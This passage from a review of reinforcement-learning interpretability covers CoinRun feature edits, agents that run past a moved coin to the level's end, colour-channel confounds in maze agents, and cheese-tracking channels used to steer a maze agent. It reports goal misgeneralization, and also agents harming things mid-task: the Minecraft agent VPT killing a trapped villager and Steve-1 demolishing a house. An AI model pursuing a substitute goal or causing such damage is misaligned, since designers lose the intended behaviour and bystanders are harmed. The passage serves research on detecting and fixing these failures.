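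The choice of measurement also affects how important a layer appears. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, removed the entire last convolutional layer from an agent that searches mazes for cheese. The agent still solved its mazes but needed more steps on average, so counting only solved mazes would have made the layer look useless. Unlike the CoinRun network, this one has connections that bypass its layers, so information could still get past the removed layer.

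### The diversity hypothesis

The edits depended on finding features that a person could name, and Hilton and colleagues found such features only in agents trained on many game levels. Their "diversity hypothesis" is that people can generally understand a network's features at a given level of abstraction, such as whole objects, if and only if training was varied enough at that level.

CoinRun's level generator varies where objects are placed, and the network's third layer locates objects. But the game has only a handful of visual patterns, and the earlier layers seem to consist mostly of memorised colour configurations. The game also has few rules, and the later layers' features are hard-to-decipher mixtures of objects.

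Generalization is the proposed link between diverse training levels and interpretable features. An agent trained on a few levels can succeed by recognising each one and recalling what to do there, but an agent trained on very many needs a coin detector that works anywhere, which is easier to interpret. The researchers expect diverse levels to lead to interpretable features only as a rule of thumb, since a feature must also be relevant to the task before training will produce it.

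To test the idea, they trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number, and extracted eight features from each agent. Two researchers, who were not shown how many levels each agent had trained on, scored how consistently each feature picked out the same objects and whether its attributions made sense. Each cell below gives the results for the two agents.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Interpretable features, researcher 1 | Interpretable features, researcher 2 |
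|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61.8%, 64.1% | 52.5%, 15% | 8.75%, 3.75% |
| 300 | 67.0%, 67.6% | 22.5%, 13.75% | 8.75%, 6.25% |
| 1,000 | 74.9%, 73.5% | 11.25%, 15% | 10%, 21.25% |
| 3,000 | 89.9%, 90.4% | 45%, 23.75% | 26.25%, 45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5%, 97.4% | 90%, 53.75% | 56.25%, 72.5% |
| 30,000 | 98.7%, 98.9% | 75%, 90% | 90%, 83.75% |
| 100,000 | 99.3%, 99.4% | 91.25%, 96.25% | 70%, 77.5% |

All fourteen agents completed more than 99 percent of the levels they had trained on, so these differences were not visible in their ordinary play. One agent, trained on 100 levels, had a value estimate that rose smoothly towards the end of each level, as if the network had memorised how many steps were left. The network's features also focused on irrelevant background objects.

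The overall trend supports the hypothesis, but as the number of training levels increased from 100 to 1,000, completion of unseen levels rose by about 11 percentage points while the average interpretability score did not rise. The researchers also disagreed widely on some scores, rating the same agent, trained on 100 levels, at 52.5 and 8.75 percent.

Hilton and colleagues admit that their scoring was subjective and noisy. They could partly guess the number of levels from the smoothness of the value graphs, and they stopped scoring once they thought the trend was clear, which introduces selection bias. They call the results mainly illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

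Some of their other observations complicate it further. When they retrained the agent with procedurally generated artwork to add visual variety, images synthesised from noise to activate particular neurons looked no better than before. Reducing the network from 12 convolutional layers to 5 helped more than any other design change, because it gathered the object features into one layer instead of spreading them over several.

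If the trend is real, failures are harder to analyze in the agents that fail more often. The agents trained on 1,000 levels or fewer lost at least a quarter of unseen levels, and on average the researchers could interpret no more than a fifth of their features.

### Later evidence from Procgen agents

Procgen is a collection of 16 games with generated levels, including a slightly different version of CoinRun. Later studies of Procgen agents are relevant to parts of the hypothesis, but the ones discussed here do not repeat the comparison of interpretability scores.

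The strongest support for the proposed mechanism comes from Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They measured the mutual information I(Z;L) between a network's internal representation Z and the identity L of the training level. It is zero if the representation gives no clue to the level and grows as the level becomes easier to infer. For the representation behind the policy, they derive the bound

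average return on training levels − average return on all levels ≤ √(2D² × I(Z;L) / N)

where N is the number of training levels and D depends on the range of possible returns. An agent whose representation ignores level identity therefore loses nothing on new levels, and more training levels tighten the bound. This agrees with the account of memorisation that Hilton and colleagues gave. It concerns generalization only, though, and a representation could ignore level identity and still be unreadable to a person.

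Garcin and colleagues also compared agents that use one shared network with agents that have separate networks for policy and value. The separate policy network held 20 percent less information about which level the agent was in than a shared network did, and the separate value network held 35 percent more. The value of a situation depends on everything still to come in that level, so identifying the level helps the value network estimate it. Features found through the value estimate may therefore be a poor guide to how the agent acts. Hilton and colleagues could use such features to explain their agent's actions because its network was shared. With separate networks, deleting a feature from the value network of a trained agent would not change its moves.

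The "if" half of the hypothesis has less support in Heist, a Procgen game in which the agent collects coloured keys and then a gem. A master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, summarised in *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, examined a five-layer network modelled on the CoinRun one and trained on unlimited levels. The author replayed the same moves in the same maze four times, changing only the object at the end of a corridor. In the later convolutional layers, the same channels responded to all the objects, at different strengths. The first layer contained channels specialised for particular objects, but a sparse autoencoder, a method for splitting mixed activations into separate features, did not recover similarly specialised features in the later layers.

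So diverse training does not guarantee one channel per object. Whether this refutes the hypothesis depends on what counts as interpretable, since a person can still describe the pattern reported in the thesis. But deleting one of those shared channels could affect the pursuit of several objects at once, and the results would probably be less clear than those in the CoinRun table. The thesis provides no test of the "only if" half, because the small network failed to learn the game from a limited set of levels.

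Pandev (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, trained five kinds of agent on ten CoinRun levels. One kind received extra reward for encountering the unexpected, and its heatmaps came to focus on platform edges and collectible objects. This does not settle whether diversity is needed, because the study did not vary the number of levels or edit the networks. The heatmaps may only show where the useful parts of ten familiar levels were.

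The experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) confirm that varying the coin's position also changes behaviour, but they measured where agents went, not their features. Outside games, *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) found that models trained on a grammar task memorised examples when the data had little diversity and learned general rules when it had a lot. At intermediate levels of diversity, training was unstable. That study used 50 random seeds for each data mixture. The CoinRun experiment had two agents per row, which would be too few to reveal such instability.

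### From a used feature to one lost level

The edits show that the agent uses the buzzsaw feature to avoid saws. They do not explain why the original agent died at saws 37 times, because the feature was in place each time. The feature may have failed to respond in some of these cases, while in others the agent may have sampled an unlikely action or been moving too fast to stop, even though the feature responded normally.

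For the death at the saw hidden behind an enemy, for example, the edit makes the proposed explanation more credible because it shows that losing the feature's signal can be fatal. But the character might have drifted too far to the right in that jump even if the saw had been visible. To find out, an analyst could restore the feature's activation at the saw's position during the hidden frames and count how many replays the agent survives. This test would change activations instead of weights. According to the Heist thesis, such an intervention can reliably redirect an agent and still work through a mechanism that the network does not normally use.

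The edited network offers a simpler test for the frame in which the original network apparently mistook the crouching character for a saw. Hilton and colleagues published the edited network's weights, so anyone with the recording could run it on that frame and the one before. If the buzzsaw feature caused the fall in the value estimate, most of the fall should disappear.

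## Agents that pursue a substitute goal: the moved coin and the Minecraft villager

The coin in CoinRun always lies at the right-hand end of the level, so we cannot tell from ordinary play whether an agent is heading for the coin or for the end. The same ambiguity arose between the pill and the floor in the maze with grass and sand. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) separated the two possibilities in CoinRun by moving the coin.

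### The moved coin

Agents trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels of the Procgen version of CoinRun. The coin was always at the end of the level and earned a reward of 10. The agents were then tested on levels where the coin lay at a random spot within the character's reach. They still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, where there was no longer a reward. Agents trained with different random seeds did the same.

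This is goal misgeneralization, because the agents' skills carried over to the new levels but their goal did not. When an agent loses its skills in a new situation, researchers call it a failure of capability generalization. *Goal Misgeneralization*, a DeepMind study, shows both failures in one agent, which had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and was trained alongside a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully and received repeated penalties. It would have received none by standing still, so following the partner was worse than getting stuck.

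Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in a small share of the training levels. When that share was only 2 percent, the agents skipped the coin in the test about a third as often as before, according to the first results the group released in 2021. Larger shares reduced the failure further. The agents trained with fixed coins had also seen 100,000 different levels, but the coin was in the same place in all of them.

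### Coins collected by accident

A moved coin often lies on the way to the end of the level, so an agent that ignores it will still run into it fairly often. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in *CoinRun* by the same recipe, and it collected the moved coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels. That was only slightly more than the 55.50 percent collected by a policy that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down-right.

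With so many levels, chance cannot explain the 3.63-point gap. But the trained agent also survives longer than a policy that walks into lava, and Armstrong and colleagues think this could account for the whole gap. Comparing the agent with their baseline therefore doesn't separate its skill at staying alive from any tendency to seek the coin.

A better baseline uses the same agent but makes the coin invisible, so the agent's skill is the same in both conditions and it touches invisible coins only by accident. Langosco and colleagues calculated this baseline and found that their agent missed visible coins less often than invisible ones, even when it had trained only with the coin in a fixed position. Either the agent had a slight tendency to go for the coin, or seeing a coin in an unusual place changed its movements in some other way.

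The DeepMind researchers repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, averaging over ten random seeds. Their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, as would be expected if it ignored the coin. They fixed this with a small change to training, scattering coins over the rightmost 20 percent of the level. Agents trained this way then collected coins anywhere in the level.

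### Attribution on the moved-coin levels

Hilton and colleagues had found a coin feature in their CoinRun network, and the coin usually raised the network's value estimate. Running past coins would be odd behaviour for such a network, so in 2021 Langosco's group tested the published network itself and found that it also ran past them. The group then applied Hilton's attribution tools to the moved-coin levels, where the coin generally no longer received positive attribution. On these levels, the factorization produced several mixed features, such as coins with buzzsaws or with coloured ground, but none that detected coins regardless of their surroundings.

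Jacob Hilton objected to the analysis of the network, though he had no doubt that the agent was heading for the end of the level. His network had been trained on the original CoinRun, which has two velocity squares in the corner of the picture. The moved-coin levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks them, so the test moved the coin and removed the squares at the same time. Removing the squares could affect the coin feature in particular, because that feature also responded to one of them.

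Hilton also pointed out that the group had used the moved-coin levels both to choose the features and to compute their attributions. A coin detector might still have influenced the value estimate on those levels, but too weakly for the factorization to pick it out as one of its few features. He suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels and then measuring them on the moved-coin levels. Even a real drop in attribution could mean either that the early layers respond less to a moved coin or that the later layers give that response less weight.

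The 2022 paper uses simpler measurements that avoid both the mismatch between versions and the choice of features. Langosco and colleagues compared the value estimates of an agent trained on the Procgen version across 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped how strongly each pixel affected the estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but they concluded only that the wall seemed more important and left open whether the coin had some influence.

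The value estimate therefore probably follows progress towards the end of the level. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, have some evidence on the separate question of whether the network registers a moved coin at all. They trained a helper program to decide when a coin-skipping agent should hand over to an expert player. A helper that received the game's picture called the expert 11.4 percent of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. Another helper received only the activations in the agent's second-to-last layer. It called the expert 6.1 percent of the time with a coin present and 13.4 percent without one, mostly near ledges.

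If those activations had clearly indicated the coin, the second helper would probably have used them. Trinh and colleagues suspect that the agent's network does not represent the coin at all. Alternatively, earlier layers may detect the coin and later ones discard the information, which would fit better with the coin feature that Hilton and colleagues found in the third layer of their network.

### "It wants to go right"

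*Goal Misgeneralization* defines an agent as having a goal in some setting if what it does there amounts to performing that task well. The network doesn't have to represent the goal internally. Under this definition, the result is often summarised as the agent wanting to go right, which is a claim only about its behaviour. Several goals may fit the same behaviour, and "it seeks the end wall" fits the moved-coin levels as well as "it goes right" does.

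Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test for whether a path τ through a game shows any goal at all. It compares two probabilities. One is

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

where R runs over the possible goals, η(R) is how plausible each goal was beforehand, and p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent with that goal would take this path. The other, p_dev(τ), is calculated in the same way over fixed rules that map what is in front of the agent to an action. Goal misgeneralization then means low reward together with p_agt greater than p_dev on average.

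They tried this test on artificial paths in a 20 by 20 grid. A lower −log p means a more probable path. For a path that led efficiently to the goal's old position, −log p was 14.1 under the goal-directed account and 30 under the fixed rules. For an agent that wandered at random because it knew only one memorised route, the figures were 72 and 69, so the test correctly favoured the fixed rules. The calculation is not feasible in a game as large as CoinRun. The test also couldn't be used to distinguish the goal of reaching the wall from the goal of moving right, because if a path is equally probable under both goals, observing it doesn't change their relative plausibility.

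Telling the two goals apart requires a level in which they lead to different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues built one by making the end wall permeable. An agent that sought the wall should stop there or come back. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time. Yet in a typical run the value estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin would have been in training. The network's policy and its value estimate had thus become tied to different substitutes for the coin. This is possible because the value estimate guides training but does not choose the moves during play.

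The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the moved coin as its example and describes the agent as going to the coin's original location. This description fits ordinary test levels, but the permeable wall shows that the policy was not heading for that location.

The agent may have learned something other than to go right. An agent that seeks unexplored ground would also have gone through the wall, because new ground in CoinRun always lies to the right. Starting the character at the right-hand end of a mirrored level would distinguish the two explanations. But the agent might fail there because it has never played such a level, and then we would learn little from the test.

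### Colour, shape and colour channels

A plausible description of an agent's goal can be misleading, as another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way to the gem. The obvious interpretation is that the agent followed colour more than shape.

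Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to test whether that was right. They first noticed that the game shrinks its picture to 64 by 64 pixels before the agent receives it. This made line-shaped objects vanish about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time, so the agent may sometimes have gone for the gem because it was the only object visible. They redrew the objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends, where both objects stayed visible.

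They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. In a baseline test, agents on their way to a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20 percent of the time, so choosing an object 80 percent of the time counted as a full preference for it. Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original study. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem.

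The explanation lies in how a computer stores colour. The network receives three separate grids, for red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green with no blue. On a black background, the objects look like this:

| Object | Red grid | Green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | line | line |
| Yellow gem | gem | gem |
| Red line | line | empty |
| Green line | empty | line |

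Suppose an agent has learned to find the yellow line using only the green grid. If it is offered a yellow gem and a red line, it detects only the gem and goes there, so it seems to prefer colour. If it is offered a yellow gem and a green line, it detects both and may well choose the line, so it appears to prefer shape. The agent finds objects the same way in both tests. An agent that uses the red grid would do the opposite, and nothing in the training favours one grid over the other.

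If this account is right, agents that choose a green line over a red one should also choose the yellow gem over the red line. Across 100 agents trained on black backgrounds, the first preference explained 56 percent of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56), a fairly strong relationship but weaker than Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape. Of another 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still playing well.

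*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found the opposite preference, with shape usually mattering more than colour. Brown and Young trained 108 maze agents on goals of various shapes and colours, then tested them on pairs of objects. The agents' choices were consistent enough to summarise with one score per object, where the probability of choosing one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to some pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90 percent of the others. However, Brown and Young used only one random seed for each training sequence, so they could not measure the variation between seeds that Ramanauskas and Şimşek had found.

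The main lesson from CoinRun is that one trained agent is not enough evidence. Several research groups have reproduced the tendency to run past the coin, using different seeds and algorithms. There is much less evidence for the more specific claim that the policy goes right while the value function favours the wall.

### Attempts at a remedy

Moving the coin in some training levels works, but only if someone has thought of the coin's position as something that might change. Armstrong and colleagues tried to remove this requirement with a proprietary method called ACE. Their agent trained on ordinary levels and then explored 50 moved-coin levels without receiving any reward. The method compared the new images with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person looked at one picture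 for each candidate and chose the coin. The agent then practised on moved-coin levels for 100,000 steps, rewarding itself according to the chosen goal.

The ACE agent collected 71.70 percent of the moved coins, against 59.13 percent for the standard agent and 55.50 percent for the policy that only moves right. A version that pursued the average of both candidate goals, without asking a person, reached 65.42 percent. The standard agent didn't get the extra practice on moved-coin levels, so practice could explain part of the gain. But in one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent turned back to fetch the coin, which better survival skills wouldn't explain.

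Trinh and colleagues let the agent ask an expert for help when it was unsure of its next action. This raised the agent's score, but it mostly asked after it had passed the coin and reached the far wall. Asking at random moments worked significantly better.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) change how training levels are chosen. Suppose that the true goal and a substitute require different behaviour in a fraction α of the training levels, and that returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always pursues the substitute falls short of the best possible return by at most 1 in each of those levels and by nothing in the others, so its average shortfall is at most α. If training only gets within ε of the best possible average return, and α is no larger than ε, the training objective doesn't rule this policy out.

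An alternative is to let an adversary choose the training levels, searching for those where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible play. An agent that ignores the coin would then meet more and more levels with a moved coin. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy plays every level as well as possible. A policy whose shortfall is at most ε under the worst choice of levels has a shortfall of at most ε under any other choice, including the levels it meets after training.

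The argument about averages shows that ordinary training can leave an agent pursuing a substitute goal, but in practice training may do better. If 2 percent of training levels have a moved coin, and an agent that ignores the coin misses it in four in ten of those levels, the agent loses only about 0.8 percent of the possible reward. Yet including that 2 percent was enough to change the behaviour of the CoinRun agents. In maze experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the adversarial methods were more robust than ordinary training but did not always prevent the failure. The approach also assumes that the designers can generate the separating levels and that the reward is correct in them.

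Another approach is to use a policy that people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a decision-tree policy trained in a small grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner. Readers of the tree could see that the agent had learned a solution for that one layout and had not learned to look for the goal. After the usual repair, retraining with the goal and obstacles in random places, the agent solved the varied levels with a tree that was still readable. A tree that worked from CoinRun's pixels would probably be much harder to read.

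Retraining may also leave traces of the old goal. When Brown and Young trained agents on one goal and then on another, the agents often remained drawn to features of the first goal, even when the second shared none of them.

### The villager under the leaves

The failures so far came from agents trained for a study. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, found one in an existing agent for Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building with blocks. The agent, VPT, learned from 70,000 hours of video of people playing and was then trained with reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe. It nearly always begins by walking to the nearest tree and punching the trunk until it has four logs.

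Much of the study concerns attention, the mechanism by which this kind of network uses earlier frames. VPT can use the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds, but it mostly used the last three or four and a few older ones, such as the moment after it had destroyed a block. The researchers found the failure by starting from a known weakness of image-processing networks, rather than from maps of this attention. These networks often recognise an object by things that merely tend to appear with it. A tree trunk in Minecraft is brown and has leaves above it, and some villagers wear brown clothes.

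The researchers first looked for villagers already standing under leaves. VPT sometimes attacked them, but the villagers ran away and it stopped attacking. So the researchers fixed a villager in place with four invisible blocks and put leaves and logs above its head. VPT usually walked up to this "villager-tree" and punched it several times. In about 30 percent of episodes it killed the villager, which takes around 20 punches.

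The attention analysis did not explain the attack either. The researchers recorded an episode in which VPT punched the villager for about three seconds and then looked up to chop the logs. For each frame, they switched off the 8,192 outputs of the attention layers one at a time. Switching off an output changed the probability of attacking only in frames where that probability was not already close to 0 or 100 percent.

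As a possible fix, the researchers blocked every attack that VPT gave a probability below 99 percent. In front of a real tree, the probability is often above 99.99 percent. With this block, VPT left the villager alone and still chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe, but then it got stuck trying to dig through the grass. This preliminary trial suggests that VPT was less certain about the villager than about a real trunk.

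### A wrong goal or a mistaken tree

Jucys and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, but they also say that VPT mistakes the villager for a tree, which is a different diagnosis. If the network detects a tree trunk where the villager stands, its perception is wrong and its goal of collecting wood is the intended one. The goal is wrong if the network recognizes the villager and attacks anyway.

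Most of the evidence suggests that VPT misperceives the villager as a tree. VPT normally opens its inventory after attacking a tree, and in one recorded episode it did the same after attacking the villager, though the inventory was empty. A picture of the activity in one of the network's image-processing layers also shows no clear boundary between the villager and the tree. VPT stops attacking villagers who run away, which fits this explanation because tree trunks don't move. But a fleeing villager also leaves the shade of the leaves, so either change could be the reason it stops.

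*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to test the diagnosis. It defines an agent as acting to bring about an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would remove the agent's reason to act that way. The paper applies this to CoinRun, where an agent still heads for the end of the level when a coin is placed right in front of it, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there. An agent's intentions also depend on its beliefs. In one of the paper's examples, a man on his way to murder his uncle accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle, so he did not intend this death even though he wanted his uncle dead.

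For VPT, the outcome to guarantee is wood. Jucys and colleagues gave the agent enough logs for its next step at the start of an episode with no villager. It usually crafted with them, though in rare cases it threw them away and went looking for trees. Giving it logs in the villager scene would test whether it attacks the villager to get wood. If it then walks past the villager, it was attacking for wood, and its error was misidentifying the villager. If it attacks as often as before, wood was not the reason.

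Testing the cues separately would show what causes the mistake. An analyst could put the brown villager in an open field, dress the villager under the leaves in white, and remove the leaves from a real tree, counting attacks over many episodes in each case. The analyst could also replace the network's activations at the villager's position with those it computes for a villager in the open. If the attacks stop, the network had failed to represent the villager as a villager. If they continue even though the new activations clearly represent a villager, a perceptual error alone doesn't explain them.

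Any answer would apply only to VPT, a single trained network. Jucys and colleagues compare themselves to a biology laboratory with one rat, and expect that retraining VPT with other random seeds could produce agents that treat the villager differently. They did find similar behavior in Steve-1, an agent built on VPT that follows written instructions. When told to chop trees while standing in a village, Steve-1 ran to a house and spent several minutes demolishing it.

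## A maze agent with two goals, seen from inside the network

It remained unclear whether the Minecraft agent misperceived the villager, partly because nobody had found where its network represents villagers or trees. Researchers could look more closely at a simpler agent. Langosco and colleagues had also trained networks to steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese, and in training one of them they always placed the cheese within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese can be anywhere, this agent sometimes ignores it and heads for the corner. This is goal misgeneralization, as with the agent that ran past the coin. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to predict when this happens and to find the parts of the network involved.

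The mouse starts at the bottom left of a maze of up to 25 × 25 squares. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. The network receives a picture of the whole maze at every step and has no memory. It has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters, and it trained on 100,000 mazes.

The 5 × 5 network is one of 15 that differ in the size of the top-right corner region where the cheese was placed during training, from a single square to 15 × 15. Langosco and colleagues found that larger regions made an agent more likely to go for the cheese wherever it was. The networks trained with the two smallest regions never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares. The 5 × 5 network sometimes goes for the cheese and sometimes for the corner, so it can be used to study what determines the choice in a given maze.

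### Predicting the turn at the decision square

If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, an agent heading for either will reach the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such levels non-distinguishing. In other mazes, the routes to the cheese and the corner split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and kept 5,239 that had a decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these, so always guessing "reaches cheese" would be right that often.

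To improve on that guess, they used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Of eleven features they tried, they settled on three distances:

P(reaches cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = 1.355 − 1.405c − 0.577s − 0.516d

Here c is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, s is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and d is the straight-line distance between those two points. All three weights are negative, so the agent is less likely to reach the cheese as any of these distances grows. If the distances are standardised, as the size of the weights suggests, a maze with average distances gives a probability of about 0.80. Moving the cheese one standard deviation further from the corner lowers the probability to about 0.49. But Mini and colleagues warn against relying on the size of the weights and trust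 their signs more, because the signs stayed the same across 2,000 random splits of the data.

The formula correctly predicted the outcome in 82.4 percent of mazes not used to fit it. Removing one distance at a time from the formula shows roughly what each contributes.

| Distances used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "reaches cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without cheese to corner | 75.9% |
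| Without steps to the cheese | 81.9% |
| Without straight-line distance to the cheese | 81.7% |
| Only cheese to corner | 77.3% |

Predictions based on the three distances make a little over a third fewer errors than the constant guess. Some of the remaining errors are probably unavoidable, because the agent picks its moves at random according to the policy's probabilities and each maze was played only once.

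The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. In an example from the group's first write-up, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the mouse detours four squares to reach cheese near the corner. In another maze, with the cheese further from the corner, it won't go two squares out of its way. The length of the detour alone would not easily explain this difference.

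Reaching the cheese is also an imperfect measure of what the agent does at the decision square. A random policy has more chances to take a wrong turn on a longer route, so the agent may reach distant cheese less often even if it is just as inclined to head for it. Peli Grietzer describes a better test in a separate statistical analysis. The group edited mazes by hand to lengthen the walk to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same, and this reliably lowered the probability of the first move towards the cheese.

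### Visual distance and walking distance

The cheese can be close to the mouse in a straight line but a long walk away. Suppose it is two squares away, behind a wall, and the route around the wall takes 20 steps. An agent that discounts reward by a factor of γ per step would value this cheese at γ²⁰ times its full worth, the same as cheese at the end of a straight 20-step corridor. If the agent attached one fixed value to the cheese and another to the corner, its choice would depend only on the number of steps to each, and straight-line distance would have no further effect.

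Visual distance to the cheese did have an effect in the regression, which Mini and colleagues take to mean that cheese attracts the agent more when it is visually close. The network receives the whole maze as input, so the cause cannot be that distant cheese is out of view. More likely, visual and walking distance rarely differed much in training. The cheese, the corner and the decision square were nearly always within the same few squares, so a policy that responded to any mixture of these distances would have earned the same reward.

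The evidence for this effect is weaker than the study's summary suggests. The two distances to the cheese are strongly correlated (0.886), which makes it hard to separate their contributions. When Peli Grietzer repeated the regression on another 10,000 plays, leaving out the straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy. He therefore has only weak confidence in the effect, and hand-edited mazes gave mixed results.

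Results from the other networks are no more conclusive. Mini and colleagues ran fits with the same three distances for 13 of the 15 networks, including the 5 × 5 one. The weights for walking distance and for the distance from cheese to corner were negative in all 13. The weight for visual distance was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one. Each fit used only about 550 mazes, so the four exceptions may be noise.

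An earlier version of the analysis had a fourth feature, the distance from the decision square to the corner. The group had expected its weight to have the opposite sign, and a reader pointed out that correlated features can produce misleading signs. The group then checked which signs were stable and dropped the feature as a statistical artefact.

Even without the disputed effect, fixed values for cheese and corner don't fit the behaviour well, because the cheese's straight-line distance from the corner matters so much. But this does not prove that the agent has two separate goals. Grietzer suggests that the agent might instead gain a little on every turn from being near the corner and a fixed amount from the cheese, without knowing that the cheese ends the game. Such an agent would be more willing to fetch cheese near the corner. He doubts that this model would predict the details, but nobody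 in the group had tested it.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The internal analysis focused on a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid, or 32,768 activations in all. The researchers ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and examined the channels whose activations changed. In channel 55, the activations were positive around the cheese and negative elsewhere, and the positive patch moved when the cheese moved. Setting the whole channel to zero made the agent slightly less inclined to go for the cheese and had no other visible effect.

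They then looked through the other channels while moving the cheese around the maze, and found ten more that followed it. Selecting channels by eye could have missed some that represent the cheese less obviously, such as by a combination of values spread over several grids. It could also have included channels that respond to the cheese but hardly affect the agent's moves. The next experiment tested this second possibility.

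### Swapping activations between mazes

If the eleven channels inform the rest of the network only about the position of the cheese, then replacing their activations with those from another maze should make no difference as long as the cheese is in the same place. Mini and colleagues tested this with activation resampling:

1. They take a maze, A, and record the network's action probabilities.
2. They generate a donor maze, B, with different walls but with the cheese at the same coordinates.
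3. They run the network on B and save the activations of the eleven channels.
4. They run the network on A again, but overwrite those eleven channels with the saved values when the computation reaches that layer. The other 117 channels keep their values from A, and the later layers run as usual.
5. They compare the new action probabilities with the original ones.
6. They repeat the procedure with a donor maze that has its cheese somewhere else.

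The donor with the cheese in the same place serves as a control. Any overwriting might disrupt the network, so a change in behaviour after step 6 would be weak evidence for the explanation by itself. If the explanation is right, the agent should behave normally with the matching donor, but with the other donor it should act as if the cheese had moved.

Across 200 mazes, the most probable action at the decision square changed in 40 percent of cases when the donor's cheese was elsewhere and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. So the channels affect the choice, largely through the cheese's position. They must also carry other information, or the 11 percent would be close to zero.

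The 40 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how often moving the real cheese to the donor's position would change the preferred action. Often it would not, because the new position may lie down the same branch or too far from the corner to attract the agent. If moving the real cheese changed the action in 45 percent of cases, the eleven channels would account for nearly all of its effect, but at 80 percent they would account for about half.

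Another control used eleven channels chosen at random from the rest. Here the researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square of 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven that follow the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven others, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the donor's cheese mattered only for the selected channels, as the explanation predicts. But replacing those channels caused an average disturbance of 0.88 even when the cheese was in the same place, which is 70 percent of the 1.26 measured when it was in a different place. The 0.88 was also larger than the disturbance from replacing random channels. According to the group's first write-up, these results were weaker than Alex Turner, who led the project, had expected.

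The researchers suspect they had picked channels with an unusually strong influence on the agent's moves, so any replacement would have a large effect. Comparing these channels with others of similar influence would test this. They also point out that the average may hide large changes at a few important squares. In a corridor there is usually only one sensible move, so the agent's move there is weak evidence of where the network locates the cheese. The decision squares are therefore more informative, and the contrast of 40 with 11 percent is the stronger evidence.

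### Steering the mouse with one activation

A more demanding test is to write a false cheese position into the network and see whether the mouse goes there. Mini and colleagues changed only one of the 32,768 activations at that layer, setting channel 55 to +5.5 at the grid position for a chosen square of the maze. The mouse often went to that square and ignored the real cheese. It was less likely to do so when the square was far from its usual route to the top-right corner, just as it often ignores real cheese far from that route.

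To measure this over whole mazes, they removed the cheese and made each free square the target in turn. For a target t steps away, they calculated

P_path = (π(a₁) × π(a₂) × … × π(a_t))^(1/t)

where π(a_i) is the probability that the policy gives to the correct move at step i of the direct route. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities, and it allows near and distant targets to be compared. On 13 × 13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each.

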